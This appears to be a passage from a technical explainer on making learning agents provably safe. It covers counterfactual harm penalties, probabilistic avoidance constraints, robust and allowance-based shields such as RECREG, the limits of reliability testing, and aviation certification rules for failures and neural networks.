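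The comparison has to be between outcomes for the same patient with and without treatment. Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, which calculates each outcome from the action and some hidden factors. Changing the action while keeping the hidden factors the same shows what would have happened. If the model's state records whether the patient would have survived untreated, the designer can label the death of such a patient "harmed" and require P≤0.01(F harmed). The mild drug satisfies this avoidance constraint, but the harsh one does not. For an agent that makes many decisions, the model would have to simulate the default policy alongside the actual one, with the same hidden factors. The main difficulty is finding a causal model that can be trusted.

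### Agents that avoid causing harm

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximize U − λ · harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. In their example, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

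An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant with a penalty for variance never chooses the free $10, and it may cancel the investment, because the penalty counts market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant with a penalty for harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return. It either enlarges the investment or takes the $10, depending on λ.

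A designer could handle the two drugs as described without a causal model, by giving deaths after the harsh drug a larger penalty. But this approach is not reliable in general. Richens and colleagues prove that for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in the effects of the actions would lead the agent to choose a more harmful action over one that is at least as good on average, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The proof assumes that the outcome matters enough to the user and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. It shows only that such a change exists, and the change may be unlikely.

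They also applied the penalty to a statistical model based on earlier trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting a 2% smaller average improvement could reduce the expected harm by 90%. No patient received a dose chosen by the method.

### Which baseline, and whose causal model?

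The amount of harm depends on the default action. A doctor who withholds the mild drug harms nobody if the default is no treatment. If the default is to prescribe the drug, the doctor harms the 30 patients in 100 whom it would have cured. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging negligence. These choices are sensible, but they require someone to decide what patients are owed before calculating harm. If the default is to do nothing, an idle agent is also harmless by definition.

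Another objection is that harm is hard to audit. A hospital can test a working care robot from its logs, because 1,000 trips for each diagnosis are enough to estimate x − y to within about 4 percentage points. But in the drug example above, no number of patient records would show whether the harm from a drug is 0 or 0.1, because the records would look the same either way. Richens and colleagues note that it is still possible to calculate an upper bound on the harm without knowing the causal model. A cautious regulator could use that bound, but in the example it is 0.2 for both drugs.

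Avoiding harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a better version of the harsh drug cures 85% of patients and kills 15%, so its harm is 0.075. Any λ above about 0.67 still favours the mild drug, although five more patients in 100 die on it. Richens and colleagues consider a large λ appropriate in medicine and use 10 and 100 for aripiprazole. One defence is that a doctor has a stronger duty not to kill than to cure. But a patient who doesn't know whether they would survive untreated has good reason to choose the drug with the higher survival rate.

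The simple comparison also misses some cases that look like harm. Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient a fatal overdose a minute before a nurse would have made the same mistake. The patient would have died anyway, so by this comparison, the pump did no harm. Richens and colleagues argue that a formal causal analysis resolves such cases, and they offer a more elaborate measure for complicated ones.

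Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose a rival definition of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) and develop it further in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). As Richens and colleagues summarize it for the simplest cases, an action is harmful if its outcome is worse than a default *value* and another available action would have led to a better one. The baseline is then a level of wellbeing, which someone also has to choose.

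Suppose that level is survival, both drugs are available, and the drugs' effects on each patient are independent. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after taking the mild drug, 16 would have survived on the harsh one. Of the 20 who die after taking the harsh drug, 16 would also have survived on the mild one, namely the 10 who would have survived untreated and 6 of the others. If we count these deaths, the two drugs are equally harmful, which conflicts with the doctors' preference. Someone might accept this result, arguing that a doctor who chooses the wrong drug has failed the patient either way.

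Richens and colleagues object that some harmless actions count as harmful under the rival definition. They add that it is too hard to compute except in simple causal models, and that it could not have been applied to aripiprazole because the drug's dose can take any value in a range.

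## What if the probabilities are uncertain or the task never ends?

Most examples so far have a definite end and known probabilities. The hospital cart's trip ends after 10 or 30 steps, and its chance of a collision at each step is exactly 1% or 0.1%. But many agents run for years, and their designers know the probabilities only roughly.

### Why a lifetime limit fails

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering an unsafe state at every step, whatever it does. The probability that it stays safe for n steps is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 37% for 10,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 for 100,000 steps. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so no policy satisfies P≥p(G ¬unsafe) for any p above zero.

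An agent can meet a lifetime limit only if its risk eventually stops or shrinks toward zero. If the cart had to keep its total risk of a collision within 5% forever, it could make one trip through the service wing and, with probability 71%, a second one. After that it would have to stay in the pharmacy for good. A factory that starts with a 1% risk of an explosion in its first year, and halves the risk every year, never exceeds 2% in total. But if the yearly risk levels off at any positive value, the total eventually exceeds every limit below 100%.

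Designers of long-running systems therefore limit the risk per unit of activity. Suppose staff repair the cart after each collision and it goes back to work. Three limits that look similar then allow quite different behaviour:

| Limit | Allows | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per trip | any number of trips, with up to 50 collisions per 1,000 on average | always using the main corridor |
| 0.1% per step, on average | a trip through the main corridor followed by 86 steps of waiting | trips through the main corridor without a break |
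| 0.1% at every single step | using the service wing forever | even one step in the main corridor |

The limit on the average has a loophole. A trip through the main corridor packs a risk of 9.6% into 10 steps, but if the cart then waits in the pharmacy for 86 steps, the average falls to 0.1%. Each delivery is as dangerous as before. A cap on every single step closes this loophole, but it also forbids one step with a risk of 1% on a trip that is otherwise free of danger. A compromise is to limit the risk over a window that starts afresh at every moment:

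P≥1(G(collision ∨ P≥0.95(G≤30 ¬collision))).

Whenever the cart is not colliding, it must have at least a 95% chance of avoiding a collision for the next 30 steps. An endless run can satisfy this nested formula.

The unit also affects whom the limit protects. Suppose an aircraft's only serious risk is a 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal failure on landing. That averages 1 in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight and ten times as much over a one-hour flight. The long flight meets a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour, but the short one does not, although passengers face the same risk on both.

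### Probabilities known only within a range

A small uncertainty about the probability of failure at each step becomes a large uncertainty about the whole run. If the cart's chance of a slip at each step is between 1% and 3%, its chance of 50 steps without a slip is between 61% (0.99⁵⁰) and 22% (0.97⁵⁰).

A *robust* MDP records such uncertainty by giving a set of possible probabilities for each state and action, usually an interval for each next state. The designer then treats the problem as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an imaginary adversary chooses whichever of the permitted probabilities are worst for the agent. The equation for the least achievable risk gains one more operation:

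β(s) = min over actions a of (max over permitted probabilities P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)),

with β(s) = 1 in unsafe states as before. If a policy has a worst-case risk of at most 5%, it satisfies the 95% avoidance constraint whatever the true probabilities are, provided they lie within the intervals.

This adversary can be more powerful than anything in the real world, because it may choose different probabilities in every state. Suppose each gust pushes a drone left with some fixed but unknown probability between 30% and 70%, and otherwise pushes it right. The drone crashes if the first gust pushes it left and the second pushes it right. If the true probability of a left push is x, the risk is x(1 − x), which is never more than 25%. But the adversary can choose a 70% chance of a left push for the first gust and a 70% chance of a right push for the second, which gives a risk of 49%.

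Chen and colleagues also plan for a worst case in their work on reach-avoid control. They accept this excess of caution because the calculation would be intractable if the adversary had to stick to one choice. They allow every distribution of disturbances within a chosen distance of an estimated one, rather than using intervals. The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This suits disturbances that vary continuously, such as wind.

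### What the guarantee costs

The intervals are usually estimated from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical formula that turns the results of repeated trials into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.

To see what this does to the cart, suppose the hospital has recorded the same number of steps on both routes and has seen collisions at exactly the true rates. With a 95% interval for each route, the 5% limit on risk allows the following:

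| Steps recorded on each route | Worst-case risk, main corridor | Worst-case risk, service wing | Largest share of trips through the main corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 15.4% | no policy complies |
| 10,000 | 11.5% | 5.4% | no policy complies |
| 100,000 | 10.1% | 3.6% | 22% |
| Probabilities known exactly | 9.6% | 3.0% | 31% |

With 100,000 recorded steps, the guarantee lengthens the average trip only from 24 steps to about 26. But 100,000 steps in the main corridor include about 1,000 collisions. Nobody would collect such data with a real cart in a hospital, so the method depends on a simulator or existing records. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that one of these is available.

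Larger models need wider intervals, because all the intervals have to be right at once. In a model with 1,000 transitions, an overall confidence of 95% requires a confidence of 99.995% for each, which makes each interval about twice as wide as it would be at 95%. No amount of data can prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the designer must either know in advance which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for any that do. If that minimum is 1%, and an action has led to the same state 368 times in a row, one can be reasonably confident that it leads to no other state.

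The method uses the intervals to compute a shield that keeps the agent's worst-case risk within the limit. It extends the 2025 shielding method of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, which needed exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the new shield allows is safe in the robust model. The shield also allows every safe policy if the worst-case risks used to compute it are exact.

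The experiments compared four shields on two versions each of three simulated tasks: media streaming, a grid with coloured bombs, and Pac-Man. One shield used the true probabilities and one used plain estimates from the data. The other two used intervals; one was given the full set of possible transitions, and the other only a minimum probability. The data ranged from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action, and the overall confidence was 95%.

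The interval shields met the required probability of safety wherever the researchers could build them. With few samples, the agents were safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the data grew, their rewards approached those of agents with exact probabilities. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The shield based on plain estimates often allowed high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently missed the safety threshold. This is expected, because a plain estimate of a risk is too low about half the time, and an agent that takes all the risk such an underestimate allows will exceed the real limit.

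Each evaluation used 15 episodes with each of three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would rule out only risks above about 6%, at 95% confidence, so the case for the interval shields rests mainly on the proof.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the reward that an agent can lose. Let η be the largest error in the learned probabilities, H the longest expected time until a run is either unsafe or safe for good, and κ the margin by which some policy beats the safety threshold. If the shield's own calculations are exact and no run can earn or lose more than B in total, the loss is at most

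2B · ηH/(κ + ηH).

With errors of 0.1%, a horizon of 50 steps and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to B, so the bound is not very informative. Reducing it to a tenth of B would require errors of about 0.005%, which would take tens of millions of samples for a slip probability of 1%. The experiments did far better than that with 20,000 samples.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

A designer might skip the model and test the finished agent instead. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the agent gets through n hours without one with probability e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A common target in aviation is less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing that an agent meets it at that confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about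 340,000 years for one unit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the classic statement of the problem for aircraft and similar systems. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testing one unit until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

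They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But as a program improves, its remaining bugs take longer to appear, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

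Faster testing helps only some systems. A flight controller that receives ten inputs per second must process 360,000 of them without failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could reach the same target after 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli point out that such slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also have to check whether each answer is right.

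The targets for road vehicles are less extreme but still demanding. If human drivers kill one pedestrian every 390 million miles, roughly, a robotaxi company would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its cars do no worse. Strictly, each change to the software restarts the count, and an agent that keeps learning never has a final version to test. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability one can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

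### What an agent cannot learn from finite data

An agent that has to learn which actions are safe faces a similar obstacle. Suppose it must choose between two oils for a factory pump that will run forever. One oil is harmless, but the other has a small, unknown probability of wrecking the pump in any hour, so its lifetime risk is 100%. The agent cannot know which oil is harmless until a test wrecks a pump.

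To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − x) hours of testing. For δ = 5%, that is about 23,000 hours if x is 1 in 10,000, and 2.3 billion hours if x is one in a billion. Since x is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of hours is enough for every x.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turn a similar example into a general theorem. They consider algorithms that, in any environment, find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that may depend on the size of the model and the accuracy required but not on the transition probabilities. Such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. This condition holds for "avoid collisions for 100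 steps" but not for "never collide", so no such algorithm exists even for this plain avoidance constraint. When they tested existing learning algorithms on an example of this kind, the number of samples needed rose steeply as the unknown probability fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem is consistent with Lu and Yi's result that a learner can satisfy a limit on probability with a moderate amount of data. Their bound goes to infinity as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and an endless avoidance constraint has no discounting (γ = 1).

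Yang and colleagues list several ways to restore a guarantee. The simplest is a finite horizon, over which a danger too rare to notice adds little risk. If the pump only has to last 1,000 hours and x is one in a billion, the wrong oil adds a risk of one in a million, so a wrong guess hardly matters.

Another way is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose a harmful oil wrecks a pump with probability at least 1 in 10,000 per hour. Then if a pump runs for 30,000 hours without failing, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its oil is harmless forever. The minimum has to come from chemistry or engineering, because the data cannot establish it, and it is wrong if the pump has a rarer way to fail that nobody thought of.

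Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, rely on knowing a different quantity, the recurrence time. Every run in a finite model eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves. The recurrence time is the number of steps after which a run has, with high probability, visited every state in that set twice. By then, the run's behavior so far is a good guide to its behavior forever. Given the recurrence time, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

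If a designer knows only the minimum probability, Perez and colleagues give a formula that bounds the recurrence time, but the bound can be enormous. For a model with just 10 states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and a tolerance of 5%, it is about 740 billion steps. The actual recurrence time may be far shorter, but the designer would need other information to know that.

The algorithm of Perez and colleagues can also be unsafe while the agent is learning. To make the agent explore, it treats every action that has not been tried often enough as certain to succeed. In the example, the agent would keep trying both oils until it had enough data on each, and might wreck several pumps. Robust shielding makes the opposite assumption about what is unknown, so it needs its data in advance. An agent that learns only from experience cannot find out that an action is dangerous without sometimes taking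 it.

### Aviation's second requirement

The rules for large aircraft require more than a low probability of failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the current American rule, sets two requirements for every catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Such a condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure".

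The first condition limits a rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, interprets "extremely improbable" as an average of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The aim is for the failure never to occur during the life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly for 60,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in the fleet. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so a fleet with 100 such conditions would have about six catastrophes on average.

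The second condition works differently. The guidance tells designers to assume the failure of any single component during any flight, "regardless of its probability". Compare two designs for a critical valve:

| Design | Chance of catastrophe on a one-hour flight | Single failure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One valve that fails once in a trillion hours | 1 in 1 trillion | yes |
| Two independent valves, each failing once in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 billion | no |

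The single valve is a hundred times safer on these figures, yet it breaks the rule while the pair satisfies it. No threshold on the probability of a catastrophe could rule out the single valve and still allow the pair.

The second condition can still be written as avoidance. The designer adds a counter for independent failures to the model's memory, gives every possible failure some positive probability, and requires

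P≥1(¬catastrophe W second_failure).

Whether a design satisfies this rule depends only on which transitions are possible, so an error by a factor of a million in a failure rate doesn't change the result. This makes the rule useful when failures are too rare to measure by testing, such as a valve that is supposed to fail only once in a trillion hours. According to FAA guidance, a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain.

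One can object that the rule sometimes forces designers to reject the safer option, and that a second valve adds weight and new ways to fail. The objection would be strong if the figure of one in a trillion were reliable. The guidance does allow narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never occur, but granting such an exception again requires a judgement about probability.

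The 2024 rule also contains something close to a nested formula. Some failures are latent, meaning that nobody notices them when they occur. Suppose a latent failure is present on 1 flight in 10,000, and a second failure, which would then be catastrophic, has a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. The total is one in a billion per hour. A latent failure on 1 flight in a million, followed by a second with a rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour, gives the same total. But in the second design, an aircraft with the latent failure keeps flying with a serious risk that nobody knows about. That design fails the rule, which requires the remaining risk after any single latent failure to be "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The rule also limits the combined probability of the latent failures to 1 in 1,000. Both designs would meet a limit on the total, as both of the drone's plans did.

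### Learned components in aircraft

A neural network in an aircraft raises all these problems together. Its developers have no list of its possible faults, testing cannot show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and a second copy of the network makes the same mistake on the same input. The FAA counts any set of failures that the designer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so two identical networks offer no protection against such a mistake. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the required level even for separately written programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and only 1% of those failures are shared, the pair fails together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate of one in a billion.

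The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition, a rule that regulators write for a novel design. It reports that during recent certification projects, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency received a proposal to embed a neural network trained by deep learning.

In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which collaborate with them. Neither level covers an agent that flies without a human partner. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

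For learned components, EASA relies mainly on evidence about how developers made them. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* calls this "learning assurance" and describes a W-shaped process, which extends the V-shaped sequence that engineers follow for ordinary systems with stages for managing data, training the model and verifying the result. The FAA already relies on similar evidence, called development assurance, for complex software. This evidence can reveal careless work, such as training data without any night landings, but it does not produce a failure rate, and a carefully trained network may still fail on a kind of input that nobody collected.

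A designer could still use such a network by following the single-failure rule. Because the network's failure must never be catastrophic by itself, the aircraft needs an independent backup. Suppose the network fails at most once in 10,000 hours, and the backup fails to catch at most 1 in 100,000 of those failures. Together they meet the target of one in a billion per hour. Testers could support the first figure with 30,000 hours without a failure, and the second with 300,000 successful tests that each start at the moment the network fails. Both are expensive but possible, whereas testing for 3 billion hours is impossible. But the two figures can be multiplied only if the network and its backup fail independently. If both depend on a camera that is useless in fog, fog can disable both at once, which counts as a single failure.

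## Can the richer specifications be enforced on an agent?

A designer who knows the probabilities can enforce a plain avoidance constraint exactly, even while the agent is still learning. The same methods work for any requirement that an automaton can turn into avoidance, though the automaton makes the model larger. An algorithm exists for one family of nested formulas, but its original tests used only small grids.

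### Dividing a risk allowance

The 2020 shield that checked every decision separately would let an agent take a 10% risk ten times in a row, because it kept no record of the risks already taken. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed their 2025 shield to keep track of them. At every moment the agent has an allowance, which is the highest probability of failure permitted from that point on. The allowance starts at the limit in the specification.

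Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also chooses an allowance for each state that might come next. Two rules restrict the choice:

- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the present allowance.
- No state may receive less than its least achievable risk.

Suppose a drone has a risk allowance of 0.05, and its next action leads to calm air with probability 0.9 and to a squall with probability 0.1. It can assign 0.02 to the calm air and 0.32 to the squall, because 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05. It could also assign 0.05 to both, or 0 to the calm air and 0.5 to the squall. If the least achievable risk in the squall is 0.4, the drone must assign the squall at least that much, which leaves at most 0.011 for the calm air. If the least achievable risk in the squall is 0.6, the squall alone would use up 0.06, so the drone may not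 take this action every time. It may still take it with probability 5/6 and a risk-free action otherwise, because the shield allows random mixtures of two actions.

An unsafe state always needs an allowance of 1. In the example with ten decisions, an agent with a total limit of 10% can therefore take the fast action only once. The possible crash uses up the whole allowance (0.1 × 1), so if the agent survives, it must choose the slow action from then on.

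The average allowance can never rise, and every crashed run has an allowance of 1, so the fraction of crashed runs cannot exceed the initial allowance, however long the agent runs. The agent also never gets stuck, because even when it has only the minimum allowance for its state, some action leads to states whose minimum allowances average no more than that.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in the shielded model satisfies the constraint, including the poor policies an agent tries early in training. A designer can therefore train the agent with any standard learning algorithm. They also prove that if the shield uses the exact least risks, the best policy in the shielded model earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit. If the shield slightly overestimates these risks, the loss of reward vanishes as the estimates improve, provided that some policy stays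 strictly below the limit.

The main assumption is that the designer knows the transition probabilities, but only for the part of the model that matters for safety. In Pac-Man, for example, the shield can ignore which coins the agent has collected, because coins don't affect the ghost. Robust shielding later replaced the known probabilities with intervals estimated from data.

The experiments covered a media-streaming buffer, two grids with bombs, two grids with a bridge across lava, and Pac-Man, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods that limit expected cost. In most tasks they learned slightly more slowly than an agent with no safety constraint. On the lava grids they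 were much slower, because the unconstrained agent could head straight for the goal while the shielded agents had to find a safer way across or around the lava.

### A backup policy and a budget for each step

An agent under this shield must choose an allowance for every possible next state as well as an action. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli simplify this decision by training a task policy for reward and a backup policy only for safety. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the risk of taking that action once and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below the budget for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

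The step budgets must add up to no more than the overall limit. An episode of known length can have the same budget at every step. For a run with no fixed end, the budgets have to shrink, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a series that falls with the square of the step number. With a 5% limit, the first step then gets a budget of 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. An agent that needs to take a risk at step 100 has almost no budget for it, even if it has taken no risks until then.

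RECREG has three modes, which require different amounts of prior knowledge:

| Mode | How the shield obtains the risk | When the protection begins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | calculates it from known transition probabilities | at the first step of training |
| Model-based | calculates it from probabilities estimated during training | once every action has had enough trials in every state |
| Model-free | learns the risk directly, without a model | only as learning converges |

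The last two modes also assume that an unacceptable risk always shows up within a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time, since it will soon hit the obstacle, but not for slow damage such as corrosion.

The number of trials needed can be very large. For example, a model might have 400 states, four actions and a horizon of ten steps. If the shield tolerates an error of one percentage point in its risk estimates, the formula in the proof requires more than 100 million trials of every action in every state for 95% confidence. Worst-case bounds like this are usually far too pessimistic, but without them the model-based mode has no guarantee during learning.

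Goodall and Belardinelli also changed how the task policy learns from a rejected proposal. In an earlier method, Recovery RL, the task policy learns as if the agent had carried out the proposed action, even when the backup policy replaced it, so it may keep proposing dangerous actions. RECREG gives every rejected proposal a value of zero, the lowest possible because rewards in this setting are never negative. The task policy then converges to the best policy that the step budgets allow. That policy may still earn less reward than the best policy under the overall limit, because an even budget of 0.5% per step rules out a single 2% risk that the overall limit would permit.

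### A gap in the safety proof

Goodall and Belardinelli claim that the shielded agent meets the overall limit if the backup policy meets it from the start and the step budgets add up to no more than that limit. Their proof includes the risk of the steps at which the task policy acts but omits the risk of earlier steps at which the backup policy acts.

Suppose the limit is 5% over ten steps, so each step has a budget of 0.5%. The first step carries an unavoidable 4% risk of a crash, and after that the backup policy is safe. Its total risk is 4%, which is within the limit, as the theorem requires. At the first step every action exceeds the budget, so the backup policy acts. At each of the next nine steps, the task policy proposes an action with a 0.4% risk, which the shield accepts. The probability of surviving all ten steps is 0.96 × 0.996⁹, or 92.6%, so the shielded agent's total risk is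 7.4%.

The step budgets guarantee only that the agent's risk is at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the budgets. Under the theorem's conditions, this bound can be as high as twice the limit. The designer can restore the original guarantee by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from the limit before dividing the rest among the steps. In the example, this leaves 1%, or 0.1% per step.

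Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a less cautious way to allocate risk, in which the agent keeps a single budget and after each step subtracts only the risk of an immediate failure at that step. But this lets the agent use the same budget twice. Suppose a drone with a budget of just over 5% flies into a valley, where it has a 0.1 probability of meeting a squall. If it meets one, it crashes with probability 0.5. Entering the valley carries no immediate risk, so the budget stays the same. If the drone meets no squall, it can then fly past a power line with a 5% risk of a crash. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Under the allowance shield, the drone would have to reserve 0.5 for the squall, which weighted by the squall's probability is 5%, leaving almost nothing for the power line.

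### How the two shields compare

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode of RECREG with the allowance shield on four small tasks:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | Allowance shield: safety | Allowance shield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
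| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

Each method missed the required safety level once, by no more than the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, even though the allowance shield permits policies at least as good as any that meets the limit. The learning algorithm probably did not find those policies among the many ways to divide the allowance. The streaming result is harder to interpret, because agents in that task can gain reward by taking more risk, and RECREG's agents failed about five times as often.

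In a wider set of tests against seven other methods, RECREG's learning modes usually reached the required level of safety, falling short mainly in the larger models. Some of the other methods also reached it, but often earned less reward.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tried RECREG on the video game Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine and sees only the screen. There are far too many possible screens for a table, so the agent trained a neural network to predict how the game continues, and the shield estimated risks by simulating runs with it. One specification required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Another required it never to run out of oxygen, get hit, or (after the start) surface without a diver. RECREG earned more than the two other safe-learning methods tested and rarely broke either specification. However, the second specification is a weak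 test because it largely describes good play, and even an agent with no safety constraint rarely broke it. Any guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

### Checking a nested formula one step at a time

Both shields limit total risk, so they allow plans like the drone's plan B, which has a total risk of 5% but sometimes leads into a squall where the risk of crashing is 50%. The allowance shield accepts that plan if the drone assigns an allowance of 0.5 to the squall and zero to the calm air. To enforce P≥0.95(G P≥0.9(G ¬crash)), which forbids plan B, the agent must track more than one number.

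Ohlmann and colleagues extend the idea of an allowance to nested formulas. In their augmented model, the policy attaches claims to every state it might reach. These claims are a truth value for each part of the formula that is true or false of a state, and a probability for each condition on runs. For the drone, the important claims are the probability of never crashing, the truth value of the inner formula, and the probability of never entering a hot state (one where the inner formula is false).

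The claims must pass two checks. *State compatibility* concerns the claims about a single state. The policy may claim a label only if the label holds, "A and B" only if it also claims both A and B, and a probability bound only if the claimed probability reaches the threshold. *Path compatibility* compares the claims about a state with those about its possible successors. For a condition of the form G Φ, the claimed probability must be zero if the policy does not claim Φ in the present state. Otherwise it may be at most the average of the probabilities claimed for the next states. For a weak until, the policy may also claim probability 1 once the run has reached the goal.

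The highest claims that pass both checks are:

| State | Never crashes | Inner formula | Never enters a hot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, start | 0.95 | true | 0.95 |
| Plan A, past the power line | 1 | true | 1 |
| Plan B, start | 0.95 | true | 0.90 |
| Plan B, no squall | 1 | true | 1 |
| Plan B, in the squall | 0.5 | false | 0 |
| Either plan, crashed | 0 | false | 0 |

Plan A reaches the outer threshold of 0.95 at the start, and plan B does not. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if every claim passes both checks, the real probabilities are at least as high as the claimed ones. This turns a requirement about whole runs into a set of inequalities between neighbouring states.

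This works only for safety requirements. Suppose a cart waits in the pharmacy forever, and the claim at every step is that it will eventually deliver with probability 1. Each claim follows from the same claim at the next step, so every claim passes the check for successors even though the cart never delivers. Such circular support is harmless for "always" and "weak until", because a run that never breaks the rule satisfies it.

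### An algorithm for continuing PCTL

Finding a policy is much harder than checking a policy's claims, because the claimed probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the augmented model has infinitely many states. Ohlmann and colleagues give a search algorithm for continuing PCTL, their fragment in which every condition on runs has the form Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂). The fragment excludes "or" and "next", and allows "not" only in front of labels.

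The formula with the hot states belongs to this fragment, but several of the more practical rules do not. The rule that exempts the crash itself, P≥1(G(crash ∨ P≥0.9(G ¬crash))), contains an "or", as do the rules that take effect when a car hits someone or approaches a school bus. The cap on the risk of each single step also contains a "next". The two compatibility checks also cover "or" and "next", so a designer who finds a policy for one of these rules by other means can still certify that policy.

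The algorithm is a form of value iteration. It starts by assigning probability 1 to the conditions in question at the states where some policy can certainly avoid trouble forever, such as the drone's state after it passes the power line. It assigns 0 at all other states.

In each round, the algorithm works one step further back. For every state, it calculates which claims the possible mixtures of actions support, given the claims already recorded for the next states. It discards a combination of claims only if another is at least as good in every respect. It may need to keep several combinations for a state, because a policy that lowers the risk of a crash may raise the chance of entering a hot state. The algorithm stops when the starting state has a combination that satisfies the whole formula.

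Ordinary value iteration for the least achievable risk underestimates the danger when stopped early. This algorithm instead underestimates the probability of staying safe, so each combination it has recorded is achievable by some policy. Ohlmann and colleagues prove this and show how to construct the policy. The policy's memory is the current combination of claims, which specifies how safe the agent still has to be.

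They also prove that the algorithm finds a satisfying policy after finitely many rounds, under what they call the generalized Slater assumption. This requires that some policy would still satisfy the formula if every threshold were slightly higher. No threshold can exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't cover formulas that contain P≥1, although the algorithm may still succeed on them.

If no policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm as written never stops, so it can confirm that a requirement is achievable but not that it is impossible. For instance, if the hospital required 98% of the cart's trips to be free of collisions and did not let the cart stay in the pharmacy, the claims would stop improving at 97% and the algorithm would keep running.

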